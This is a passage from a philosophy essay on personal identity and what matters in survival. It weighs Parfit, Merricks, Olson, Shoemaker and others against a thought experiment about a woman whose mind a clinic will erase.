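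Even if the fission argument succeeds, it shows at most that identity is not necessary for what matters, and the woman wants to know whether identity is enough. In fission, a mind continues without the person, and erasure, assuming she survives it, is the reverse. Someone could therefore agree that you should care about Lefty, who isn't you, and still hold that you should care about anyone who is you.

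### Do the underlying facts matter?

Parfit has another argument that does apply to her. In "The Unimportance of Identity", he argues that if a person's continued existence just consists in certain other facts, only those facts can matter. His example is someone who has become irreversibly unconscious, as in the mindless case. This person's being alive just consists in their heart beating and their other organs working. If it is no good to anyone that these organs keep working, it doesn't matter that the person is alive.

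Mark Johnston reasons in the opposite direction, holding that facts with no importance of their own can acquire it from what they make true. On this view, someone might say that a beating heart is good because it keeps the patient alive, and being alive is good. Parfit replies that this treats language as more important than reality, since the word "alive" adds nothing to what we know about the organs. His argument is convincing here, because a thousand years of unconscious breathing seem worth nothing to the woman, whether or not we call them her life.

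Parfit's argument is less convincing about erasure. Suppose the renewed body will be in pain, and the woman survives because the same brain is still working. Parfit would ask whether it matters in itself that this brain, and not another, will feel the pain. It may not seem to, but if the pain can be hers only when this brain feels it, many people would say that it matters a great deal for that reason. They would be following Johnston, and it is harder to accuse them of caring only about a word.

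### Surviving without self-concern

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the common assumption that I am justified in feeling special concern for a future person only if that person will be me. Olson and David Shoemaker both separate survival from such practical concerns. Gurba (2023) sets out and criticises their positions in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*

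Olson treats survival as a biological matter and leaves ethicists to decide when it is rational to care about one's future and who is accountable for what. He suggests that such concern and accountability are closely connected with psychological continuity. They usually accompany identity, because in real life the same animal nearly always has the same mind, but they need not. An animalist at the clinic could therefore say that she will certainly survive the erasure but has no more selfish interest in what happens afterwards than if she were going to die.

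David Shoemaker thinks that no single relation supports all our practical concerns. Each concern depends on a kind of ownership, such as whether a past action or a future experience is one's own, and different kinds of ownership have different requirements. Responsibility for an action depends on keeping the parts of one's mind that contribute to the will. People can also share responsibility for what they did as a group. Self-concern may require something closer to full psychological continuity.

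On this view, the woman's family could reach different answers about blame, savings and property. If she stole a ring at seventy-nine and the clinic then erased her mind, blaming her might make no sense, because nothing that led her to steal it remains. Before the erasure, she might have had little reason to save for her old age. But it could still be right for her to keep her flat, if ownership doesn't depend on having the same mind.

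Gurba objects that this ignores the role of the word "I" in practical thinking. When the woman decides to see a dentist on Friday, she has to think of herself as the one who will go. The "I" in her plan refers to the being whose persistence is in dispute. Gurba concludes that no theory of how that being persists can be neutral about responsibility or self-concern.

This is a good point about ordinary plans, but an erasure destroys every intention, so she can't plan to do anything afterwards. At most, she can arrange for things to happen to her. The objection is stronger when applied to what she will feel. If "I will be in agony on Friday" is literally true, Olson needs to explain why she should be as calm as if it were true of someone else. He could say the sentence alarms us because the person in pain is usually psychologically continuous with us. That explains the alarm, but not why it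 would be a mistake in her case.

### Merricks's defence of identity

The philosopher Trenton Merricks thinks these discussions confuse two questions. The first is what it is for a future person to have what matters in survival for you. In *Self and Identity* (2022), he answers that it is appropriate for you to anticipate that person's experiences from the inside and to have self-interested concern about them. The second is why this is appropriate, and he answers that it is because the person will be you.

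Merricks agrees with Parfit that what matters in survival does not consist in identity, but he thinks identity explains and guarantees it. His argument depends on the view that people endure, meaning that a person is wholly present at each moment of her life. On Lewis's theory, only a stage of her is present at each moment. If people endure, the one who wakes up in pain tomorrow is identical to the one worrying about it today, rather than a later stage of the same person. According to a review of *Self and Identity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Merricks also argues that every good explanation of what matters implies identity. He therefore has to reject Parfit's conclusion about Lefty and Righty.

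Merricks opposes theories that require you to keep the same values, desires and projects. In one of his examples, a vampire's bite makes you evil. This would be bad for you in ways that ceasing to exist would not be, because you would still be there as an evil person. He argues that rival theories cannot account for all the ways such changes are good or bad for people. The same reasoning applies to erasure. If the woman still exists after losing her mind, a week of pain would be a further misfortune for her. Anyone who thinks erasure is just like death has to say that the pain would make things no worse for her.

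However, Merricks is an anticriterialist, so he has no general test for whether she will survive. She has to settle that in some other way before his theory can help her. The theory also implies that, if she survives, she has reason to look forward to everything good that happens afterwards. A small child has an interest in growing up to enjoy adult pleasures, even though the child can't imagine most of them yet. So the theory may be right about her too, even though she can hardly imagine enjoying things with tastes she doesn't have.

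### Forty good years or a week of pain

When Parfit asks what matters in survival, he means what makes it matter to us at all, whether it will be good or bad. A theory of what matters should therefore apply to both happy and painful futures. Two choices can test this, each of which the woman must make on purely selfish grounds.

In the first choice, she can have her mind erased, and whoever then has her body will enjoy forty good years. Or she can die painlessly, and a stranger will enjoy forty equally good years. In the second, the clinic will erase her mind whatever she says, and she chooses whether the person who then has her body or a stranger will suffer a week of severe pain.

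If she survives, Merricks's view implies that she has a selfish reason to choose the good years for herself and the pain for the stranger. By Leibniz's argument, she has no such reason in either choice, and Parfit should say that she has little or none. Ehring goes further than Parfit in *What Matters in Survival* (2021). He defends "Survival Nihilism", the view that no relation to a future person gives anyone a basic reason for self-interested concern, even in ordinary life. On this view too, she has no basic selfish reason in either choice.

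But someone might be indifferent in the first choice, because forty years as somebody unrecognisable seem no better to her than death, and still badly want the stranger to have the pain in the second. McTaggart pointed to this kind of fear almost seventy years before Williams described his torturer. He asked whether a man at the gate of hell would stop regretting his position, on selfish grounds, if he knew that he would lose his memory on the way in. He added that people who believe in reincarnation care what will happen to them after their next death, though most of them expect to forget this life. This is awkward for Leibniz, because his four steps work just as well if we replace the throne with a torture chamber, and they then imply that the man should not mind going there.

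McTaggart's examples involve the loss of memory alone, so they don't show that people would still be afraid if they were also going to lose their character. If the woman is still afraid in that case, she could be making a mistake that Lucretius describes. A man who pictures birds tearing at his corpse pities himself because he imagines himself standing beside it, still able to feel. Lucretius says he fails "to pluck himself with all his roots from life". This mistake explains why someone might shudder at the mindless case. But unlike a corpse, the body will feel pain after an erasure, and if the woman survives, she will be the one feeling it.

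Uncertainty about survival doesn't explain the difference either. Suppose she thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that if she does, the good years would be worth 100 points to her and the pain minus 100. The uncertainty halves both, so she should want the good years as much as she fears the pain, unless she already had some reason to treat them differently.

### Is it consistent to want one and not the other?

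She may have such a reason, because severe pain is bad for almost anyone, whatever they love or believe, while the value of a good life depends much more on what someone is like. Her marriage, her music and the things she still hopes to do are part of what makes a life good for her. If she will care about none of them, forty years of somebody else's marriage and hobbies may mean nothing to her now.

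This explanation is consistent, but it also commits her to views about other futures. A week of intense bodily pleasure depends on character about as little as a week of pain does, so she should want that pleasure for herself after the erasure rather than for the stranger. Other misfortunes do depend on character. If the renewed woman will fail in a career that means nothing to her now, she should be as indifferent to that failure as she is to the forty good years. If she fears every misfortune and wants no pleasure, she is not following this principle.

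The two choices also differ in that the first is partly about whether she will exist, while the second is only about how things will go for her if she does. The woman's wish to avoid pain might be like Greene's desire for dental treatment, which gives nobody a reason to stay alive. She might have no reason to want to exist after an erasure, but still want to avoid pain if she does.

To test this, suppose the clinic is going to erase her mind anyway, and she can choose whether it pays for a comfortable year for the person with her body or for a stranger. If she chooses herself, she cares how her later life goes and was indifferent only about whether to have one, which is a consistent position.

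It does cause trouble when a life contains both good and bad, as every life does. If pain after the erasure counts against existing and nothing good counts in favour, then forty happy years with one toothache would be worse for her than death. She could avoid this by saying that good experiences can make up for pain but can never give her a reason to exist. This is also consistent, but she would have to explain why good experiences stop counting once they have made up for the pain. Or she could admit that the forty years are worth something to her, and that she thought them worthless only because she was comparing them with the life she was about to lose. In that case she should prefer erasure to death, if only slightly.
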